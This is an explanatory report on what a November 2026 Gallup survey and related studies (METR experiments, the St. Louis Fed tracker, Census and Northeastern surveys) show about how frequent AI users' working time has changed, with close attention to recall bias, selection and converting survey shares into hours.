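# How frequent AI users say their working time has changed: the Gallup survey of November 2026 and the evidence around it

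## What the Gallup survey asked and what it found

Gallup, an American polling and consulting company, has surveyed employees about artificial intelligence (AI) at work since 2023. In practice this mostly means chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini that answer questions and draft text on request. On 16 November 2026 Gallup published *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), which covers frequent AI users, its term for employees who use AI at work a few times a week or more. These employees said they now spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort.

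These four items differ in kind. A person can hand searching and writing at least partly to a chatbot. Collaboration depends on colleagues, who may use AI little or not at all. Mental effort is a judgement of how hard the work makes a person think, not a use of time. It can stay level while the work changes, for instance if drafting gets easier but the effort saved goes into checking the draft.

Kemp's summary of the findings gives the direction of each answer but no percentages, question wording, answer options, field dates or sample size. According to the summary, "most" frequent users, meaning more than half, reported no change in collaboration and mental effort. It gives no such proportion for searching and writing, so the people who answered "less" could be a large majority or only the biggest group. It also doesn't give the size of any change, so "less" time searching could mean two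 minutes a day or an hour.

The answers also depend on how well people remember their work before they used AI, and people often misjudge how they spent their working hours. Their work may also have changed for other reasons. An employee who started using AI in 2024 and became a manager in 2025 may write less today mainly because of the new role, and answering a question about what has changed "since using AI" requires the employee to separate the two effects.

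### How Gallup finds and weights its respondents

Gallup polls US employees through the Gallup Panel, a standing group of adults who answer its surveys, and describes the method in *Artificial Intelligence*, its running index of AI use at work. It recruits panel members by random sampling, unlike opt-in web panels, whose members sign themselves up, often for a reward. For each poll of employees, Gallup takes a random sample of panel members who are at least 18 and work full time or part time for an organization in the United States. They fill in the questionnaire online.

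People who answer the survey differ from those who don't, and Gallup corrects for this by weighting. If people without a college degree make up a larger share of the country than of the respondents, their answers count for more, so that the sample matches the population. Gallup weights by gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region, using targets from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. The targets describe all adults, including those without jobs. Gallup does not list occupation, industry or ease with computers among the characteristics it uses. A panel that answers on the web could therefore contain a somewhat larger share of keen software users than the workforce does, and weighting would remove only the part of that difference associated with age, education and the other listed traits.

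Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, used answers from 23,717 employees, collected between 4 and 19 February 2026. Of these, 28%, or about 6,600 people, were frequent users. For a group that large, the sampling error on a share near 50% would be little more than one percentage point in either direction. If the November questions went to a comparable sample, sampling error is a minor concern compared with the wording of the questions and the accuracy of respondents' memories. Gallup warns that question wording and practical difficulties can introduce error or bias into its findings.

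Gallup counts employees as "total" AI users if they say they use AI at work a few times a year or more. Frequent AI users, the group in the November result, say they use it a few times a week or more. Gallup also reports separately on employees whose organization has implemented AI, based on what the employees know. In August 2026, 49% of employees said their organization had done so. Gallup's commentary at one point describes this as 49% of US organizations, which is a different quantity because a single large employer accounts for many employees. Gallup added a "don't know" answer to this question in the third quarter of 2025 and advises against comparing later figures with earlier ones.

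### The growth of frequent use

When Gallup first asked, in 2023, 11% of employees used AI frequently. Two years later the share was 19%, according to Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*, and it has risen every quarter since. It reached 26% at the end of 2025 (Kemp, *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*), 30% in the second quarter of 2026 (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*), and 32% by August 2026.

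| Survey | Daily | A few times a week or more | A few times a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 11% | 21% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 8% | 19% | 40% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 10% | 23% | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 12% | 26% | 46% |
| February 2026 | 13% | 28% | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 15% | 30% | 52% |
| August 2026 | 16% | 32% | 53% |

The rise has slowed from four points in the third quarter of 2025 to two points in each quarter of 2026. Among people who use AI, though, the share who use it frequently is still growing, from about half in 2023 to six in ten now. Half of the frequent users in August 2026 worked with AI every day.

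Because of this growth, "before I used AI" means different dates for different respondents to the November survey. Unless the workforce changed a great deal in size, at most about a third of the frequent users of August 2026 could have been frequent users in 2023. More than a quarter became frequent users within the past year. Some respondents have to think back three years, to a time when the tools were much weaker, and others only a few months. They also differ in how much practice they have had. A newcomer may still be learning how to phrase a request, while a colleague with three years of daily use may have forgotten how long a first draft once took.

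### Who the frequent users are

Frequent use rises with rank. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 51% of leaders used AI frequently, compared with 36% of managers and 26% of individual contributors, the employees who manage nobody. In 2023 the shares were 17%, 15% and 9%. Gallup describes the gap between leaders and individual contributors as widening, and it did grow from 8 to 25 percentage points, but leaders were about twice as likely as individual contributors to be frequent users in both years. Individual contributors probably still make up most frequent users, because the rate for the whole workforce, 30%, is much closer to theirs than to the leaders', which is only possible if leaders are a small part of the workforce.

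The kind of job matters at least as much. Kemp found that at the end of 2025, 40% of employees in remote-capable roles used AI frequently, against 17% in other roles. A remote-capable role is one that a person could reasonably do from elsewhere, whether or not they do, and is usually a desk job. In 2023 the shares were 13% and 8%, so the gap has grown both in percentage points and as a ratio. Kemp suggests that the kind of job explains part of the difference by rank, since leaders more often hold office jobs where the tools are easy to apply.

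Industries differ in the same way. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 57% of employees in technology were frequent users, compared with 36% in professional services and 19% in retail. More recent figures cover only daily use. In August 2026, Gallup found that 44% of technology employees used AI daily, up from 31% at the end of 2025. The share was 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in the remaining seven industries.

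The frequent users in the November survey are therefore more likely than the average American employee to work at a desk, and they probably spend more of their day searching and writing. They have also kept using AI. Employees who tried a chatbot, found it useless for their job and stopped are not frequent users, and Gallup has found that lack of usefulness is the most common barrier to using AI. The difference between frequent users and everyone else is thus partly due to selection. Kemp similarly takes the stronger productivity gains that frequent users reported in the February survey as a sign that people who find a clear use for AI keep using it. Jones found in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (2026) that AI users also tend to hold better jobs to begin with.

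In its list of workplace findings, Gallup reports that workers who use AI frequently are twice as likely as others to fear losing their jobs to it, so they are not simply enthusiasts. This fear could affect their answers about time in either direction, since a worried employee may play down what the tool can do or may already see it taking over their work.

### What employees use AI for

Employees use AI most often for the same two activities on which frequent users report spending less time. Kemp found that in the second quarter of 2026, 51% of AI users used it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research, and 39% for general assistance or problem-solving. Far fewer used it for data science or analytics (18%), making presentations (17%), coding assistance (16%), or automation (16%).

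These percentages describe everyone who uses AI at least a few times a year. Frequent users were more likely than infrequent users to use it for every purpose Gallup measured, and the gap for writing and editing was one of the widest. Presumably, then, more than 51% of the group that answered the November questions write with AI, though some do not. A frequent user who uses AI only to write code has little reason to report spending less time on prose. So the share who answered "less" for writing or searching must depend on how many people use AI for that task as well as on how much it helps them.

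The same reasoning makes the result on collaboration less surprising. Task, scheduling or project management is the closest to working with colleagues among the purposes for which Kemp gives separate figures for frequent users, and only 21% of frequent users and 9% of infrequent users use AI for it. Frequent users are also especially likely to use AI to manage email and other communication, which could shorten some exchanges. But most of the common uses change what one person does alone at a screen. They would affect time with colleagues only indirectly, for example if an employee asked a chatbot a question instead of asking a colleague.

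People seem to have kept using AI for much the same purposes as the number of users grew. In a 2025 survey, Gallup found no meaningful change in the purposes employees named since it first asked in the second quarter of 2024. More than six in ten AI users in the 2025 survey used chatbots or virtual assistants, 36% used writing and editing tools, and 14% used coding assistants.

Joyce Hatzidakis, a teacher who spoke to reporters about an earlier Gallup survey, gives an idea of what may lie behind an answer about time spent writing. KSL reported that she uses a chatbot for messages to parents and recommendation letters. She scribbles a note without worrying about the wording, tells the program what tone she wants, rereads the result and has the program edit it again if it is not quite right. She also gets fewer complaints from parents. Whether she spends less time writing depends on whether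 rereading and re-editing count as writing. If they do, her writing time may have fallen less than her effort, and neither would reflect the drop in complaints.

Gene Walinski works at Home Depot, a chain of hardware stores, and uses an AI assistant to answer questions about supplies he does not know well. In an account carried by KIRO 7, he said that without it there would be "a lot of shrugged shoulders" and customers who leave without an answer. Because he would otherwise not look these things up, he may well spend more time searching than he did before, which benefits his customers. His answer to a question about time alone would then suggest that AI had made searching worse.

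### Productivity gains and changed work

In May 2026, before it asked about searching and writing, Gallup asked employees about AI's effects more generally. In organizations that have implemented AI, 65% of employees said it had a positive effect on their productivity and efficiency, while 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done in their organization. Gallup concludes that for most workers AI speeds up existing ways of working and does not bring new ones. The November result fits this conclusion quite well, since respondents said searching and writing take less time, while for most the part of work that involves other people has not changed.

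The contrast between 65% and 14%, however, partly reflects which answers Gallup counts. The 65% combines "somewhat positive" and "extremely positive" answers, while the 14% includes only the strongest form of agreement. Counting only the strongest answers to both questions gives 17% and 14%. The first question also concerns the employee's own productivity and the second the whole organization, which an individual contributor in a company of thousands is much less able to judge. On their own, the two percentages are therefore weaker support for the conclusion than they appear, though it may still be right. Kemp notes that it agrees with studies of firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, where chief executives reported a minimal effect of AI on productivity over the past three years.

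Both figures exclude employees whose organization has not implemented AI or who do not know whether it has. Since 47% of employees said in the second quarter that theirs had, the 65% comes to roughly three in ten of all US employees. Its base includes people in those organizations who seldom or never use AI themselves, as Kemp notes of the identical 65% in the February survey. The November result covers frequent users wherever they work, so it cannot be compared directly with the 65%.

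Writing and searching are the most common uses of AI, but they have the lowest productivity ratings among the uses for which Gallup gives a figure. In the second quarter of 2026, 68% of those who used AI for writing and editing said it had a positive effect on their productivity, as did 65% of those who used it for search or research. The figure was 77% for coding and for automation, 76% for presentations and 75% for data analysis. These ratings don't necessarily contradict the survey's finding that people spend less time on writing and searching, because respondents rated AI as a whole, not each use separately. Someone who both writes and codes with AI counts in both groups. People who code with AI also tend to use it frequently, whereas almost everyone who has tried a chatbot has used it for writing, so the writing group includes many people who rarely use AI and expect little from it.

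Reported productivity gains varied more with the number of uses than with the kind. Of employees who used AI for one or two purposes, 45% reported a positive effect on their productivity. The share was 66% for three or four purposes, 78% for five or six and 90% for seven or more. Kemp cautions that this does not prove that using AI for more purposes raises productivity, because people who get more out of AI look for more things to do with it and some jobs offer more ways to use it. The same caution applies to the November answers.

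Reported effects on productivity also varied by rank and occupation. Among AI users, 21% of leaders called the effect on their productivity extremely positive, compared with 13% of individual contributors. In the February survey, health care workers and people in technical and professional jobs reported larger gains, while workers in service jobs and in office and administrative support were more likely to report little effect or a negative one. The result for office support is surprising because those jobs involve plenty of writing and looking things up. If AI shortens those tasks, many of these workers do not experience the result as higher productivity.

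Gallup has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells workplace advice, including advice on AI adoption. Its article on AI and productivity ends by inviting leaders to contact the company for help. This interest bears most directly on claims that managers are the key to AI adoption, since Gallup also sells manager training. Gallup reports that, among employees of AI-adopting organizations, 78% of those who strongly agree that their manager supports AI use are frequent users, compared with 44% of the rest. That difference could also arise because managers are more supportive where AI is already useful. It is harder to see how Gallup would profit from finding that most frequent users notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. But as an adviser on AI adoption, it is not neutral in choosing its questions and headlines.

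Everything Gallup has published on these points is self-report, meaning what people say about their own time or effort. Self-report is cheap to collect from thousands of people, and it is hard to replace for mental effort, which nobody else can observe directly. A randomized experiment gives AI to some people at random and compares them with the rest. Selection therefore cannot explain a difference between the groups, though the tasks may be shorter or tidier than real work. A software log automatically records what a worker did in email, documents, meetings or other programs. It does not depend on memory, but it misses whatever happens away from the screen, and a document left open for an hour may have been read for only ten minutes. In a time diary, people account for a whole day, activity by activity. This is also self-report, but it covers a recent day and has to add up to 24 hours, so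 time saved on one activity must be recorded under another.

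## What workers' memories of their own time can show

To say whether they have spent less time writing since they began using AI, employees have to recall how long writing used to take, estimate how long it takes now, and decide how much of the difference AI caused. Most probably answer within seconds from a general impression rather than working through these steps, and that impression can be wrong on any of these points.

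### What a respondent has to work out

People remember little of their routine work. An employee may remember a report that took up a whole weekend in 2023 but not the ordinary emails of that month. If they judge the whole period by that weekend, they will remember their work as slower than it was. People who can't recall their old routine often infer it from their present one and their beliefs about what must have changed. After a course they expected to help them, for instance, people tend to remember their earlier ability as worse than it was, and so see an improvement even where there was none.

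Many people think of chatbots as tools for writing and looking things up. Employees who answered only from that belief would report spending less time searching and writing. They would report no change in collaboration, because they would have no particular expectation about it. Kemp's summary of the November survey shows this pattern, but a real change in working time would produce it too. The answers on mental effort are harder to explain by belief alone. Someone who assumed that AI makes work easier would presumably report less effort, and most frequent users did not.

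Estimating the present is easier than recalling the past, but it is still difficult because people often write and search between calls or in the middle of other tasks. It is also unclear whether writing a request to a chatbot counts as writing, or reading its reply as searching. Estimates of total working hours have similar problems, and people who say they work very long weeks usually record fewer hours in a time diary. If an employee overestimates past and present by the same proportion, the comparison still shows the correct direction of change. It can show the wrong direction if the error differs between the two, for example because the employee leaves out minutes spent waiting for a chatbot, which don't feel like work.

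Employees asked how their working time has changed may compare it with the time they used to spend or with the time their current work would take without AI. Suppose an employee used to write four reports a week at two hours each and now uses AI to write eight at one hour each. Writing takes eight hours a week in both periods, so the correct answer to a question about remembered change is "no change". Without AI, the eight reports would take sixteen hours, so AI saves eight hours a week. An employee thinking of that saving may well answer "less time" to a question about the total.

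Finally, the respondent has to judge how much of the difference is due to AI. Someone hired in 2023 would probably write routine documents faster by 2026 anyway, through practice. A growing workload, on the other hand, can hide time that AI has saved.

### The METR experiment with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared what people believed about AI's effect on their time with its actual effect. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran the study with 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

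Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not reserve the easier ones for AI. They could use any AI tool, or none, on 136 tasks and had to work without generative AI on the other 110. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

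The researchers defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative number means that AI saved time. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers adjusted for this with a regression. The adjustment reduced the measured slowdown from 34% to 19%.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the developers thought they had needed 48 minutes with it, but the average was about 71. Outside experts had also predicted savings, of 39% among 34 economists and 38% among 54 machine-learning specialists.

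The developers were fairly good at judging how long tasks took. They reported the duration of each task themselves, and when Becker and colleagues recalculated the slowdown from the length of the screen recordings, it was 25%, compared with 24% from the self-reports for the same tasks. Forecasts also correlated fairly well with actual durations (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so the developers could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged the difference AI made, even though they had recently done similar work with and without it. Frequent users in the Gallup survey had to compare their present work with a period that could be years in the past.

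Even so, the developers might have answered Gallup's questions about searching and writing correctly. The researchers labelled what happened on screen during 74 of the tasks and found that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for or reading information. They spent a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output, and were idle slightly more. A smaller share does not always mean fewer minutes. If a task takes 19% longer, the minutes spent on one activity fall only if its share drops by more than about a sixth. But a worker can truthfully report less time searching and writing even when the whole job takes longer. None of Gallup's four items covers the time spent directing and checking an AI.

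Self-reports of past tool use can also be wrong. The only developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to be roughly 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the slowdown might disappear with practice. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. With his tasks included, the apparent gain for experienced users fell to about zero.

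Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from the slowdown. These developers knew their own code very well, which left less for the AI to contribute, and the projects averaged more than a million lines. The AI also lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. None of this applies to an office worker drafting a routine letter. The misjudgement may apply more widely than the slowdown, since it concerns how people assess a tool, but the evidence for it comes from only 16 developers.

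### Later measurements with newer tools

The 19% slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025, and METR thinks developers have since benefited more. In August 2025 it began a second experiment, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the returning developers, AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. Both intervals include zero change.

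METR considers these figures a likely lower bound because the developers who expected most from AI were reluctant to take part. They did not want to do half their work without it, and a pay cut to $50 an hour made the offer less attractive. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases where AI saves the most time.

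Timing the work also became harder because developers increasingly used agents, AI programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, and turned to unrelated tasks while the agents ran. Office workers who have AI draft a document while they answer email will face the same difficulty if a survey asks how long they spend writing.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Respondents gave different answers to two wordings that should have been roughly equivalent.

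Speed and value differ partly because people take on work they would not have done without AI. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI made no difference to the other 90% of the week, the person appears almost four times as fast (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9), though the website may hardly matter to the job.

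The median respondent estimated in retrospect that the gain in value in March 2025 was 1.3 times. Becker and colleagues found a slowdown during a period that included that month, but they studied different people and measured speed instead of value. METR's own staff, who knew of the earlier experiment, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but the staff could also have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may consist largely of people with strong views on AI.

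In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant worked with AI. Each was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, and had eight hours of active work to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The result indicates how quickly the tools are changing, but it does not compare either model with working without AI.

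### Selection and the missing comparison group

Selection distorts the Gallup survey and METR's second experiment in opposite directions. The experiment lost people who liked AI too much to work without it. Gallup's result leaves out employees who tried AI and gave it up, who probably gained less from it than those who kept using it.

Frequent users also differ from other employees in ways that affect how much they write and search. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) found that in early 2026 nearly 46% of employees with a household income of $180,000 or more used AI frequently, compared with about 19% of those below $48,000. By occupation, the share ranged from about 57% in computing and mathematics to less than 15% in transport. If AI saves frequent users an hour a week, a warehouse worker who started using it would not necessarily save the same amount.

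Even for the frequent users themselves, the summary of the November result gives no comparison group. Employees who seldom use AI may also spend less time writing than three years ago, for example because their employers have replaced long reports with short messages. Subtracting their change from that of the frequent users would remove such general trends:

estimated effect = change among frequent users − change among similar employees who seldom use AI.

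This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Matching them by occupation, rank and age makes that more plausible, but it is harder to match them by enthusiasm for AI or by how much work suited to AI each person has.

### Following the same people over time

Makridis, an economist at Gallup and Arizona State University, used Gallup's repeated surveys of its panel members. The data cover 33,743 workers aged 20 to 65 between 2023 and early 2026, and more than 60% of them answered at least twice.

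The group of frequent users changed quickly. Of those who used AI frequently in one survey, 77% still did in the next one they answered, 16% had cut back to occasional use, and 7% had stopped or almost stopped. Of the occasional users, 28% had become frequent users. Over several surveys, losses of this size could remove from the group many of the people whom AI did not help.

Makridis then examined how much workers thought AI had improved their productivity. Comparing different people at the same time, he found that frequent users gave ratings 1.11 standard deviations higher than workers who rarely or never used AI. This is a large gap; a standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread. He then compared each person's answers across surveys, which removes the effect of permanent traits, such as an optimistic temperament, that raise all of a person's answers equally. The gap shrank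 to 0.18 or 0.39 standard deviations, depending on what else he adjusted for. Makridis calls this drop "consistent with selection into frequent use".

Those smaller figures apply to workers with average trust in their organization's leadership. The estimated gain from frequent use rose by 0.61 to 0.72 for each standard deviation of additional trust. Most of the original gap remained among workers with high trust, but it disappeared or reversed among those with low trust. Selection explains much of the average difference between users and non-users, but not all of what workers report.

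The question closest to mental effort in Makridis's data is how often people feel burned out. Where the employer had communicated no clear plan for AI, frequent users scored 0.115 standard deviations higher on burnout than workers who rarely or never used it. A clear plan appeared to offset most of that difference when Makridis compared different people, but when he followed the same people over time, the offset was too small to distinguish from zero. Burnout can result from long hours or a bad manager as well as from hard thinking, so even a firm result would be only indirect evidence on Gallup's item about mental effort.

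Following the same people over time cannot rule out influences that change along with their AI use. An employee may start using AI in the same month as a promotion, and the promotion may change both their work and their mood. People may also become more engaged in their jobs first and then start trying new tools. Makridis notes that AI use was not randomly assigned and does not present the results as proof of cause. The panel also measures perceived productivity, so Becker's developers, who believed AI had sped them up, would have reported a gain in such a panel too.

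Gallup could rely less on memory by asking its panel members in every survey how many hours they spent writing in the past week, then calculating the change itself. Workers who went from occasional to frequent AI use between two surveys would have reported their hours at the time, both before and after the switch. They could still misestimate a single week, but their beliefs about how AI must have changed things would have less influence on the answer for the earlier period.

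### From shares of people to minutes of work

Even if every respondent remembered perfectly, the share who report "less time" would be a poor measure of how much time the group saves in total. In a hypothetical workforce of 1,000 employees, 300 are frequent AI users, in line with the 30% that Kemp reported for the second quarter of 2026. Before using AI, each of the 300 spent ten hours a week writing.

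| Frequent users' answer (invented) | People | Change per person, minutes a week | Total change, minutes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time, by a little | 150 | −10 | −1,500 |
| Less time, by a lot | 30 | −60 | −1,800 |
| No change | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| More time | 30 | +40 | +1,200 |
| All frequent users | 300 | −7 on average | −2,100 |

In a survey, 60% of frequent users would correctly say that they spend less time writing. But their average writing time has fallen by only seven minutes a week, or about 1%. If the other 700 employees' writing time has not changed, the average for the whole workforce has fallen by about two minutes. The 180 people who answered "less" are 18% of all employees. The 30 who save an hour each are 3% of employees, and they account for more than half of the minutes saved, before subtracting the time other users lost.

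If those 30 people each saved five hours a week instead of one, every answer in the survey would stay the same, but the average saving among frequent users would rise from seven minutes to 31. Real savings also seem to be very uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 9% of workers accounted for more than half of the hours workers said AI saved them.

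The same conversion applies to Gallup's actual result. In August 2026, 32% of employees used AI frequently, so the "most" who reported no change in collaboration or mental effort could be as few as just over 16% of all employees. Even if every frequent user had reported spending less time searching, they would have made up only about a third of the workforce.

### Why the margin of error leaves these problems out

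For a simple random sample, the usual margin of error for a share is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the share who gave an answer and n the number of people who responded. The factor 1.96 sets the range so that it would include the true share of such answers in about 95% of repeated samples. With p at 50% and 6,600 respondents, roughly the number of frequent users in Gallup's February survey, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. Weighting the answers usually makes it somewhat larger.

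The formula covers only the luck of which people end up in the sample. Suppose that half of all frequent users really spend less time writing but, because of faulty memories, 60% would say so. A survey of 6,600 of them would give about 60%, with a margin of 1.2 points. A survey of every frequent user in the country would have no sampling error, and it would still be ten points too high. Statisticians express this by splitting the average squared error into two parts:

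average squared error = bias² + standard error².

In this example the bias is 10 points and the standard error is about 0.6, so the typical error is almost 10 points exactly. Quadrupling the sample would halve the standard error but barely change the typical error. The formula also doesn't account for selection. Even a perfect sample of frequent users would include no one who gave up on AI.

### The case for asking people anyway

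METR has measured how far self-reports can be off, but it still uses surveys because it considers them cheap, broad, and a useful complement to experiments, which are expensive and often hard to apply to the questions that matter outside them. Its first experiment covered 16 developers, while Gallup reaches thousands of employees in all kinds of jobs, including many jobs that researchers are unlikely to study by experiment. METR advises AI companies that run such surveys to define precisely what they want to measure, and suggests prioritizing managers or productivity researchers over individual contributors as respondents.

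Surveys can also cover work that software doesn't record. A shop assistant who asks a colleague where a part is kept is searching, and a teacher who drafts a note by hand is writing, but a log of their computer use would show neither. The developers' accurate reports for single tasks suggest that people can describe such work reasonably well if the question is about something recent and clearly limited. "How long did you spend looking for information yesterday?" is such a question, although the answers would have to be compared over time or between people to show anything about AI.

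Asking workers is also still the only direct way to learn about mental effort. In interviews with Becker and colleagues, one developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some may have found the work easier even though it took longer, a benefit the researchers could not have detected by measuring time.

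## Surveys that count the hours saved

Kemp reports that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, but not how much less. Several other surveys give a sense of scale because they asked workers for an amount. Most ask about time saved across the whole job, meaning how much longer the same work would have taken without AI. Their totals therefore don't show how much time was saved on searching or writing, and the surveys have no counterpart to Gallup's items on collaboration and mental effort.

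### About two hours a week for each user

Since 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked about generative AI in a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. They publish the results as the GenAI Adoption Tracker. Recent rounds reached roughly 5,000 people each, according to Dolan's *How workers are actually using generative AI on the job* (2026).

Only workers who used generative AI for their job in the previous week get the question about hours. They are reminded how many hours they worked that week, then asked to imagine the same week without generative AI and say how much longer they would have had to work to get the same things done. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) gives the question's wording. It was published by the St. Louis Fed, which is Bick's employer and one of the regional banks that make up the US central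 bank.

This question is easier to answer than one that requires people to remember how their working time changed, because it is about last week and holds the amount of work constant. But respondents still have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, and the developers in METR's first experiment misjudged this kind of difference.

In November 2024, a third of users said they would have needed an extra hour or less without AI, and about a fifth said four hours or more. The average saving was 5.4% of a user's working time, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.

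The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports answers to a similar question asked in March 2026. Of all workers, 55% said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. The most common task was searching for information or technical help (37%), followed by writing and generating ideas (32% each). The Census Bureau defined AI broadly enough to include voice recognition. Three in ten of the workers who had used AI on the job had not done so in the past week, and only the remaining seven in ten answered the question about hours.

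Respondents answered in ranges, so calculating an average requires assumptions. The table below uses the midpoint of each range, six hours for the open-ended top range, and a loss of one hour for people who said they had lost time because of AI.

| Extra time needed without AI | Share of past-week users | Hours assumed per person | Hours per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than four hours | 15% | 6 | 90 |
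| Three to four hours | 15% | 3.5 | 52.5 |
| One to two hours | 31% | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| Less than an hour | 25% | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| None | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| AI took additional time | 3% | −1 | −3 |
| Total | 99% | – | 198.5 |

The average is about two hours per user, close to the tracker's figure, but it depends a good deal on how many hours people in the top range saved. It would be 1.8 hours if they saved five hours each and 2.6 if they saved ten.

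The Census Bureau's headline was that about a third of these workers completed tasks one to two hours faster. The hours appear to refer to a whole week's work, not to each task. The workers who gave this answer were 31% of those who had used AI in the past week, or about 12% of all workers. CBS News, in *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026), instead applied the third to all 55% of workers who use AI on the job, which would be 18% of the workforce.

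### From users' hours to all work hours

Most workers did not use AI in the week in question. To find the share of all work that AI saves, Bick and his colleagues count these people as saving nothing. If users and non-users work equally long weeks, the conversion is

share of all work hours saved = share of workers who used AI × share of users' hours saved.

For the second quarter of 2026, Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, put the savings at 2.2% of all work hours. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a St. Louis Fed commentary on the data, adds that 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 5.5% of users' hours, which is again 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Spread over all workers, users and non-users alike, the saving is

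0.392 × 2.2 hours ≈ 52 minutes a week, or 52 ÷ 2,400 ≈ 2.2% of a 40-hour week.

The Census answers give nearly the same estimate. About 38.5% of workers had used AI in the past week (70% of 55%). At two hours saved per user, that averages 46 minutes across all workers, or 1.9% of a 40-hour week. The agreement suggests that people answer this kind of question similarly in different surveys, but respondents in both could be overestimating their savings to the same degree.

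The total is small partly because workers used generative AI in just 6.3% of all work hours in May 2026. Savings of 2.2% amount to about 21 minutes for each hour spent using it, so an hour's work with AI would have taken roughly 81 minutes without it. Even a tool that doubled people's speed whenever they used it would save only 6.3% of hours at this level of use.

Savings have grown since the end of 2024, when they came to 1.4% of all hours. Most of the increase seems to come from new users. The share of employed adults using generative AI for work in a given week rose by about 39% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Total savings rose by 54% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. Savings per user therefore grew by only about a tenth, though the tools improved a great deal in that time.

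The answer options may hide some of the improvement. The tracker's highest option is "more than 4" additional hours, so someone whose saving grew from five hours to fifteen would give the same answer both times. Newcomers may also save less time than experienced users and lower the average.

Saved hours are not the same as extra output, so the St. Louis Fed used a standard economic model and wage data to estimate that the 1.4% of hours saved in November 2024 amounted to a 1.1% gain in productivity. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* that the tracker does not directly measure what businesses produce.

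### A small group with most of the savings

The hours saved vary widely around an average of two per user. Lazer and colleagues, at Northeastern University, surveyed 38,375 American adults between 21 June and 11 August 2026, including 20,275 workers, whether employees, self-employed or gig workers. They defined AI users as the 45% of workers who use AI for their job at least once a month, which left out another 10% who had tried it only once or twice.

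A third of all workers were users who said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. In a group of 100 workers, that means:

| Workers | Number | Hours saved per person each week | Minimum total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not regular users | 55 | Counted as zero | 0 |
| Users saving less than an hour | 12 | Less than 1 | 0 |
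| Users saving at least one hour but less than eight | 24 | 1 or more | 24 |
| Users saving eight hours or more | 9 | 8 or more | 72 |
| All workers | 100 | – | 96 |

If each of the 100 works 40 hours, the minimum of 96 hours is 2.4% of the total. The true figure must be higher, since few people will have saved only the lowest number of hours in their range. If the nine saved ten hours each and the 24 saved three, the total would be 162 hours, or about 4%. On these figures, AI saves only a few percent of all working hours, even though one worker in eleven saves a full working day or more.

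The time savings are unevenly distributed in the Census answers too. Under the assumptions above, the 15% of past-week users in the top range, who make up about 6% of all workers, account for almost half of the hours saved.

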